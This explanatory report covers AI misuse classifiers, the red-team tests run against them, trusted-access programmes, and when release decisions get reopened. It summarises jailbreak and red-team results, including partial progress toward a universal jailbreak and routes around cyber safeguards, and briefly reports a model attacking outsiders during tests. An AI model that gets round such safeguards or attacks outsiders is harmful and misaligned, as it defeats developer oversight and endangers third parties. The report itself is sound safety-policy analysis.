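A rule such as "no help with biological weapons" does nothing until software can apply it to millions of differently worded requests. Anthropic gets there in roughly five steps:

1. **Rules.** Staff write what Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution, which sets out what to allow and what to block. It might allow an explanation of how snake venom lowers blood pressure, for example, but not advice on making a toxin more potent.
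2. **Training data.** They assemble examples that follow the rules. For the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and added simulated attempts to get around the safeguards. It favoured long tasks by AI agents because these enable the most widespread abuse.
3. **Classifier.** Anthropic's cyber safeguards have two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which decides, together with the probe's verdict, whether to block the conversation. Most traffic never needs the slower second check.
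4. **Testing.** Testers measure how many harmful requests the classifier catches and how many harmless ones it stops, and try to defeat it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 had to write exploits for the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some of the work by then.
5. **Threshold.** The developer decides how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it.

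A classifier can wrongly flag a request outside the restricted category, such as a pupil's question about cell division (a false positive), or miss a request inside it (a false negative). Developers can reduce false negatives by adding a safety margin, deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones.

These definitions depend on the category of the request, not the user's intentions. Anthropic's restricted category includes dual-use research, so a classifier that blocks a well-meaning virologist's request for help with such research is working as Anthropic intended. A developer could therefore have no false positives and still turn away many people who mean no harm.

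These rates also depend on what is counted. Anthropic's 5% is a share of sessions. An outside project, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from an academic test and measured the share it refused. The project warns that such rates can go out of date, because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model.

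### A thousand harmless requests for each harmful one

Misuse is rare, like the signs of psychosis that OpenAI's detectors look for, so most of the requests a misuse classifier stops are harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier stops 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, which is about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one.

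The ratio comes from this formula:

harmless requests stopped per harmful one caught = (harmless share × false positive rate) ÷ (harmful share × detection rate)

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the ratio of false alarms to correct detections. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it to about 100 to 1. This is why developers put so much work into training classifiers not to flag harmless requests.

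They can also move the threshold, but then they catch fewer harmful requests. This table uses invented detection and false positive rates, again for 10 million requests of which 100 are harmful.

| How readily the system blocks | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests stopped | Harmless stopped per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when very suspicious | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 13 |
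| When fairly suspicious | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 105 |
| When slightly suspicious | 99 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,010 |

Moving from the middle setting to the most cautious one catches four more harmful requests and stops 90,000 more harmless ones, or 22,500 for each additional harmful request caught. If every fallback wastes two minutes of someone's time, that comes to 750 hours per harmful request. Losing that much time would not be worthwhile to stop one spam email, but it might be if the request would have helped someone build a biological weapon. This is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each area.

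The 99% in this example applies to each request separately. If each harmful request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore also look for patterns across requests. Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep all traffic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect such attacks and partly to find false positives. Customers with confidential data give up some privacy as a result.

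### What outside testers found

Before launch, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. A partner also sent Fable 5 individual harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, which suggests that a longer attempt might have succeeded.

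Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from reporting. This finding led to the model's temporary withdrawal in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws, and concludes that the researchers had got into the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities behind it.

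If other public models can do the same, the breach added little risk, but it still showed that the safeguards did not always work as Anthropic intended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extremely strong.

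Anthropic hired several organisations to test Fable 5.1, which replaced Fable 5 in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version gives their results:

- **Trajectory Labs** spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it obtained one with the help of a second, weaker model, which supplied critical steps.
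- **10a Labs** sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- **Gray Swan** ran an automated attacker that tried to get information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

These are good results, but a criminal group or a government could spend much longer than 74 hours. All of these tests also concerned hacking, so they are weak evidence about the biology classifiers. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make these jailbreaks so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

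Classifiers also offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, though it did not believe such states were prioritizing this.

### Why almost all biology was off limits, and what changed in August

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough for Fable 5, because the model could do more real scientific work and well-resourced groups might disguise dangerous projects as ordinary research.

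Harmless and harmful biology are often hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from.

In one of Anthropic's exercises, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists in plant disease. This suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise, though six teams are too few to settle the matter. Anthropic judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but found this much harder to judge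 than with earlier models.

It therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. The blogger Mowshowitz called the range of affected questions "(sometimes comically) broad" in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A reporter for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got a fallback, though the model soon answered the same question normally.

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and used the revised constitution to produce new training data. After retraining, they checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

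| Now usually allowed | Still blocked |
|---|---|
| Interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms | Virology |
| Learning biology | Toxicology |
| Many clinical tasks for health professionals | Molecular design, including for drug development |

Biology requests that were still blocked now went to Opus 5, a newer and stronger model than Opus 4.8, so users lost less capability on them.

The 85% figure measures convenience more than safety. If only one request in many thousands is harmful, fallbacks could drop by 85% whether the new classifier caught all the harmful requests or missed half of them. Anthropic did not publish a detection rate for either the old or the new classifier with the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new one catches fewer harmful requests. They also cannot tell how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes and how many are dual-use requests that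 Anthropic wants to block.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 came out to everyone on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 stayed limited to vetted partners. Anthropic kept the biology safeguards but changed the cyber rules. Any user could now have Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but Anthropic still blocked it from doing so in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. This rule helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders normally have their own source code and attackers often don't.

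The new model was also better at attacks. Without safeguards, it produced working exploits in 98.0% of attempts on the Firefox test. Anthropic widened the safety margin in response but still expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch because the classifiers had become more precise. Flagged cyber requests continued to go to Opus 4.8, not the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's system card does not explain why, but Opus 5 had succeeded in 52.4% of attempts on the same test, so it would have been a much riskier substitute.

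Blocks can also make the model worse at permitted work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) noted that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands. The two models have the same weights, so differences in training are unlikely to explain the gap, and Anthropic attributes it to the cyber safeguards in a footnote. A customer using Fable 5.1 for ordinary engineering could therefore get worse results without ever asking about security.

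Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November with the same basic arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards in the version for everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for the other version.

The reasons for restricting biology still applied. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another 16-hour exercise, in which 13 of 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model could not yet replace the rare experts, but wanted the company to say what result would have changed its mind.

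### Launching early or waiting

Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline with further testing.

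The argument for this order is that most people wanted the model for tasks that were not blocked, and the people who were blocked would not have had Fable 5 during the delay either. They could still use Opus 4.8. Anthropic may also have learned more easily from real use than from tests which harmless questions its classifiers were stopping.

Students usually lost little, because Opus 4.8 is good enough to explain what a protein is. A patient with several illnesses and confusing blood test results may have lost more when the better model was unavailable. Patients using an app built on the API could lose the most, since they might get no answer at all if the app's developer had not switched on the fallback.

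The block hurt professional researchers most. Anthropic says Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its own protein scientists. A university biologist limited to Fable 5 could not get that help in June, or after the August revision. Launching early did not cause this, since the biologist would not have had access in June if Anthropic had waited. But a block that a developer presents as temporary can last a long time for the people who need the model most.

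Some early enthusiasts also overlooked what Anthropic had blocked. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said that wide availability would let defenders work as fast as attackers. But Fable 5 passed many of the relevant tasks to Opus 4.8, so at launch it gave most defenders little they didn't already have. Boehm's point applied better to Fable 5.1, which could search source code for flaws.

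People who might be harmed by a request that the classifiers miss have the strongest objection to an early launch, whether or not they use Fable 5. Waiting would have delayed that risk. But a broad block should miss fewer harmful requests than the narrower one that replaces it, so much of the added danger comes later, when Anthropic narrows the block. Anthropic's case for launching early is therefore reasonable as long as it tests each such change as strictly as the original release. The case would be easier to trust if Anthropic published how many harmful requests the classifiers missed before and after each change, along with the drop in fallbacks.

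## Giving verified users more than the public gets

A classifier that evaluates only the request has to treat everyone who sends it the same way. Under trusted access, the developer also checks who a user is and what they want the model for, and applies fewer restrictions to the users it approves. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopted this approach for their strongest models.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that is hard to judge. It could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a criminal who wants to exploit them. The word "my" is the only sign of a legitimate purpose, and the model can't check it. Both people can paste in the same file, and much important software is open source, so a criminal can download the code.

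Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has let all users ask the model to find flaws in source code. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists related tasks that the public model still passes to a weaker one, including writing exploits and penetration testing (simulating an attack to see how far an intruder would get). Defenders need these too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and urgent. At Anthropic, verification therefore matters less for finding a flaw than for showing that someone could exploit it.

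### How the programmes began

OpenAI started its pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity and the first it had trained directly to find software flaws. Teams that wanted an even more capable or permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

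Anthropic began with a much smaller group, announcing Claude Mythos Preview in early April but giving it only to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a wide release, and wanted to give the organisations behind critical software time to fix their flaws before attackers had a similar model. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

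OpenAI presented its approach as more open than Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and to give the highest tier a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". But OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted teams on 7 May, a month after mocking Anthropic's restricted release as "fear-based marketing". Both companies were choosing which defenders got access, though they disagreed about how many to approve.

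Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that Google would give a version of the model without cyber guardrails to its internal teams and to trusted defenders in its Fairwind Program. Other customers would get Argon later, starting with those who pay for the API or the Google AI Ultra subscription, while Google adjusted the guardrails using feedback from early testers.

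| Programme | Who gets in | What they get | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations that many others depend on, if they meet security requirements | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default, for monitoring |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security teams and, in the lowest tier, individuals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber blocks | No extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data |
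| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted life scientists | Mythos models with safeguards suited to professional research | Safeguards in all other areas stay on |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Verified individuals and teams | Fewer refusals, and special cyber models in the highest tier | No data theft, malware, or destructive or unauthorised tests |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Vetted organisations with a suitable research purpose | OpenAI's main models for biology | Only the uses in the approved application |
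| Fairwind Program (Google) | Trusted cyber defenders | Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails | Monitors can stop the model while it works |

OpenAI has continued to make cyber versions of its models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that one of them, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on a test of attack scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. The comparison means little because the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

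### What a security team has to show

Anthropic has published the most detailed rules. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers on 6 October, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains how to qualify for each.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
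| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Proof of a security record, such as an accreditation or a past test report | Authority to test such systems, and a reason the middle tier is not enough |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

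Suppose a hospital's IT staff have used the public model to find a possible flaw in their booking system. To confirm it with Claude, they may need Anthropic's Defense Access. If they hire a firm to break into the system and show what an intruder could reach, the firm needs Red Team Access and separate approval to work for customers. Specialized Access would be for a team testing something like an airliner's flight software. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier with the US government.

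Some requests remain forbidden in every tier, including those that would cause physical damage or interfere with an election. Anthropic also forbids any request with "stated malicious intent", but this rule will only stop attackers who reveal their intent.

Applicants must also declare that they protect their accounts. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop allowing long-lived keys. The two higher tiers also require background checks, devices the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic.

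Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a security worker who was blocked by Claude Code, applied under the earlier version of the programme, and was approved for dual-use work only a few days later. Red Team reviews, however, currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand.

### Access for biologists

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and R&D World reported that the program began by inviting selected US organisations. Approval covers only the user's field. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's first plan for biology access, in June, was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A vaccine researcher's work doesn't require help with breaking into networks, so the cyber safeguards hardly hinder it, and they limit what a thief could do with the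 account.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the form for its main models, asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. Organisations can get OpenAI's most capable biology models through a separate application for GPT-Rosalind.

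The form covers insider risk in unusual detail. The institution is asked to confirm that staff can report misconduct, that it regularly reviews who has access, and that a named person watches for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone breaches the terms using its credentials and this harms a third party, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to do so. This liability gives a university a financial reason to supervise its researchers.

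Under an earlier OpenAI programme for life scientists, approved institutions got more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocked answers associated with making weapons.

### More than 10,000 flaws

By early June, about two months after Glasswing began, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity software flaws, about 200 per partner on average. This is good evidence that the model helps defenders find serious flaws, but it doesn't show how much safer anyone became.

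A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic acknowledged that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. The total number of flaws found also includes those that partners might have found with a model already on the market. Security experts cited in Axios's article on GPT-5.4-Cyber argue that many flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit. A more informative figure would be the number of serious flaws the partners fixed that attackers with a similar model would otherwise have used.

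Google reported that the security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, in software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, but Google did not say whether anyone had patched it.

Glasswing's early rules may have slowed some repairs. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic later let them share flaws with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure standards. Sharing matters because several companies may depend on the same code when only one of them is a partner. Large US banks with access to Mythos also passed findings to smaller banks without access.

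None of these figures measure the risk that trusted access creates. To judge that risk, outsiders would need to know how often approved users misused a model or lost control of an account, and what happened as a result.

### Tiers for biological AI tools

All these programmes decide what to give each user. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes that developers also consider how dangerous the tool is and in what form people get it. Its paper, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), covers tools trained on biological data, such as those that predict how a protein folds or design a virus for gene therapy. The paper draws on case studies, interviews with specialists and a workshop.

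They sort tools into four levels of risk. Level 1 would include a tool that predicts whether one protein will bind to another. Level 2 might include a general model trained on proteins from many species that nobody has validated in a laboratory, and level 3 a model that redesigns a common gene therapy virus to evade immunity. Level 4 would include a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do.

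| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Offering a tool only through an API lowers the requirement by one level (except at level 1), because the developer keeps control and can watch for unusual use. Google DeepMind already makes a similar distinction with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it through an API, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

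The checks become stricter as the risk rises. To identify a legitimate user, a developer might only confirm an email address and an affiliation. To establish a reason for access, it might also inspect an identity document or hold a video call, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. For a specific project, it might read the grant documents and speak to one of the user's colleagues who knows the plans. When a customer's sequence resembles a pathogen's, companies that make DNA to order often ask for more than this, including a signature from the institution's biosafety officer.

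The framework's main advantage is that it adds no paperwork for harmless tools. Its main weakness is that many biological tools come from small academic groups, which may lack the staff to check users year after year and the expertise to rate the risks. Carter and Butchello suggest that shared platforms could host the tools and check users.

### The argument for verification

The case for trusted access depends on four premises:

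1. Whether a dual-use answer causes harm depends on who receives it.
2. A developer can check applicants well enough to tell likely defenders from likely attackers.
3. The access stays with the people the developer approved.
4. Defenders gain more from the access than attackers gain from whatever gets through.

If all four are true, giving verified users more does more good than answering everyone or refusing everyone.

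The claim that harm depends on the user fits OpenAI's example well, since the same list of flaws can be used for repairs or break-ins. It applies poorly to tasks with almost no honest use, a category in which Anthropic put ransomware and mass data theft in July 2026. Users could not get Anthropic's blocks on these tasks lifted by applying to its verification programme.

It also leaves out harm that a model causes against its user's wishes. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during UK AISI's tests in July, even though UK AISI is about as trustworthy as a user can be. Trusted access can increase this risk, because approved users give the model security tasks with fewer blocks. Limits on outgoing traffic help against thieves and also restrict what a misbehaving agent can reach. Anthropic requires these limits only in the two higher tiers, but a Defense Access user could also leave Mythos running for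 hours.

### What checks can establish

A passport and a selfie show who an applicant is, but not what they intend to do. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 50 of them want to cause harm, and the developer's checks stop 90% of those 50 but also 10% of everyone else. Five of the 50 would get access, and the developer would turn away 995 honest applicants.

Letting in five attackers is much better than letting in all 50, and having to show identification might deter some of the 50 from applying. But the checks are weakest against the attackers who could do the most damage, so the five are unlikely to be a random sample. An intelligence service can set up a real company, wait a year and hire certified testers, which a teenager who wants to break into a school's network cannot do.

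Verifying a user's qualifications doesn't rule out misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A developer that checked only degrees, employers and publications might have approved people like them.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes adapting the method banks use to detect money laundering. Banks verify a customer's identity first and then watch for suspicious transactions. They need both steps because identity checks alone miss a customer whose behaviour changes gradually, and monitoring alone may reveal misuse without showing who is responsible. Under the proposal, research institutions would vouch for the scientists they already vet and supervise, the model's outputs would be screened, and each user's behaviour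 would be analysed over time. This is more convincing than relying on identity checks, but an institution that is part of a weapons programme would also vouch for its staff.

### Who gets shut out

Every stricter check also excludes some honest people. The Red Team rules reduce this problem by accepting different kinds of evidence. A well-known security firm can qualify with a single proof, such as an accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A brand-new firm cannot qualify this way, however skilled its staff are.

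Security requirements can exclude the organisations that most need help. A small hospital with outdated systems may be unable to adopt phishing-resistant logins by 15 December, and so lose a tool that could have found the worst flaws in those systems. Relaxing the requirement would make it easier for attackers to steal the hospital's access, so it is usually better to help the hospital meet it.

Applicants outside the United States face further obstacles. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organisations could get it, though Anthropic was working with the government to include others. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military,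 intelligence or law enforcement customers. The concern about an applicant's legal environment is reasonable, but an honest electricity company can't change its country's laws, and it may run the same software as an approved American competitor.

Experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello similarly worried that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person to help assess applicants' information, instead of leaving this to automated checks. That may be fairer to applicants from little-known institutions, but it takes longer and costs more.

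The choice of who gets access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that an advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. If two companies sell similar security services and only one can use Mythos, the other may lose customers even if its staff are just as good. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Developers with this much influence over a market should at least publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals and let applicants appeal. Anthropic publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

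Developers can let more people benefit from a model by giving them its results instead of direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this approach. Claude Security, a product for business customers, uses Mythos to scan their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers can't tell Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is also letting approved companies build Mythos into defensive products, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

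This makes access much safer, but it doesn't establish whose code is being scanned. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that customers own. If a dishonest customer uploaded someone else's code, they could use the list of flaws to find where to attack, then write the exploit themselves or with another model.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and copied results

Glasswing members are moving to the Specialized Access tier, which allows 25 users per organisation. If all 200 organisations used every place, 5,000 people would have access. If one account in 1,000 were stolen each year, attackers would gain five of the most powerful accounts annually. Replacing keys often limits how long a stolen key remains useful, but a thief might need only a day. Capping the number of users helps because it leaves fewer accounts to steal.

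Insiders are harder to stop because they are supposed to have access. A background check may reveal a criminal record but not a recent bribe. Detecting misuse therefore depends on monitoring, which privacy protections can limit. Anthropic normally keeps data on everyone in the cyber programme, but customers already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal use.

Anthropic is also introducing a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring continues but the data stay on infrastructure the customer controls. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. This protects confidential code and should work well against stolen accounts, which the customer wants to find as much as Anthropic does. It would be much weaker if a dishonest insider reviewed the alerts, or if the whole organisation were dishonest.

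A model's outputs can spread even if the account is secure. An exploit is text that anyone can copy, and a tester may keep it on a laptop long after losing access to Mythos. Verification can limit who uses the model to make new exploits, but the organisation has to guard the ones it already has.

### Whether defenders keep their lead

Defenders usually have their systems' source code and can test those systems without hiding, and a good repair stops every attacker who would have used that flaw. But an attacker may need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and fix most of them. Giving defenders the better model first is meant to outweigh this disadvantage, so the benefit depends on how long their head start lasts and how fast they can make repairs.

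Suppose a Glasswing partner finds 200 serious flaws and can repair 10 a week. The partner will have finished if attackers get a similar model after six months, but 160 flaws will still be open if they get one after four weeks. Finding flaws faster would not reduce that number unless repairs also sped up.

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Around 1 May, *Anthropic Launches Claude Security* (bayesiansapien, 2026) had already reported that UK AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as capable as Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, less than a month after Anthropic announced its model. Attackers could not simply use everything GPT-5.5 was capable of, because OpenAI trained its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and reserved its more permissive version for vetted teams. The post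 therefore went too far in concluding that offensive AI of this strength was now generally available.

Anthropic's cheaper models have caught up quickly too. Opus 5.5, which the public could use by early October, scored 81.3% without safeguards on a test of rediscovering known flaws, compared with 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. The public version of Opus 5.5 has safeguards, so its release did not give attackers the same help. But more and more models now need either effective blocks or identity checks.

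A model with public weights would bring a bigger change, because nobody could verify its users or monitor what they did. OpenAI expected such models when it launched its programme in February, and gave this as a reason to supply defenders first. Defenders would still benefit from their head start after such a model arrived, because flaws that partners had already repaired would stay repaired. Anthropic has therefore begun to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Its $35 million in credits for open-source security, announced in August, will partly fund patching and work to automate repairs.

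Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the strongest cyber tools, but Glasswing reached about 200 organisations in its first two months. Restricting a model makes most sense while attackers have nothing comparable and defenders are using the time to fix vulnerabilities. Once attackers can freely download an equally capable model, identity checks on the restricted one would mainly block honest defenders who can't pass them.

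## When a release decision is reopened

A release decision depends on facts that can change after launch, such as who uses the model, what tools it has and what the law allows. The context has changed when one of these facts differs enough from the developer's assumptions that the reasons for the release may no longer hold. This can happen in six main ways.

| What changed | Invented example | What the developer has to reconsider |
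|---|---|---|
| New tools or permissions | A chatbot gains the ability to send email | How much harm the model can do by itself |
| New users | An assistant for office staff goes on sale to schools | Who is exposed and how vulnerable they are |
| An incident | An agent wipes a customer's records | How likely that harm is |
| New evidence of capability | An outside laboratory gets better results from the model than the developer did | Whether the original tests found the upper limit |
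| A better safeguard | A new classifier makes fewer mistakes | Whether an old restriction is still necessary |
| A change in law | A country bans a use the developer had allowed | Whether the developer may offer the use at all |

A better safeguard usually lets a developer loosen a restriction, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology block in August, while the other changes more often call for a tighter one. A developer that waits for complaints will tend to loosen restrictions too soon and tighten them too late, because it hears much faster about restrictions that are too tight than about those that are too loose. A customer whom the model refuses may complain within the hour, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a model.

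Some changes also happen too gradually to prompt a review. ChatGPT's shift towards non-work use took a year, and OpenAI had no obvious reason on any single day to reconsider the product's scope.

### When a developer must update its risk report

Meta commits to publishing a new preparedness report, "as appropriate", when it releases:

- a frontier model it has trained from scratch;
- a significant update that took substantially more computing power than the last version with a report, or that crosses a risk threshold;
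- an existing model with changes that materially increase its dangerous capabilities, such as new tools or the ability to control robots.

It may also publish a report at any other time it sees fit, for example when regulations change. It says it would update an existing report after changes such as a major incident involving the model or a move from a closed deployment to an open release.

A modified model keeps the original's risk rating unless the change is "material", a word the framework does not define. The missing definition matters most when small changes add up. For computing power, Meta compares an update with the last version that had a report, so several small increases would eventually require a new report. It names no such baseline for capabilities. If Meta compared each version only with the one before, ten small improvements could each pass as minor but together produce a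 much more dangerous model.

The EU's Code of Practice has a broader rule that requires signatories to update their reports to the AI Office when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, new ways of using the model, better testing methods, and serious incidents or near misses. The incident may involve a similar model instead of the developer's own. For example, after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in UK AISI's tests, other developers with comparable agents could have had grounds to review their own reports.

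The Code also sets deadlines. If the developer itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before it offers the changed model. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. Each report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, so the developer records some of the grounds for reopening a decision at the time it makes that decision. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

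### Four ways to respond

If a review finds that the original decision no longer fits, the developer can narrow the release by removing some users, uses, tools or countries, or widen it by adding them, as Anthropic did when it expanded Project Glasswing. It can also roll the model back to an earlier version or withdraw it from all users.

Rollback and withdrawal work only when the developer runs the model. OpenAI can switch ChatGPT to an earlier version for everyone who uses it. After OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, the Marketing AI Institute quoted Roetzer, who pointed out that a developer cannot roll back copies of published weights. New licence terms also do little to restrict the use of those copies. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to look before launch for faults that it could fix later in a hosted service.

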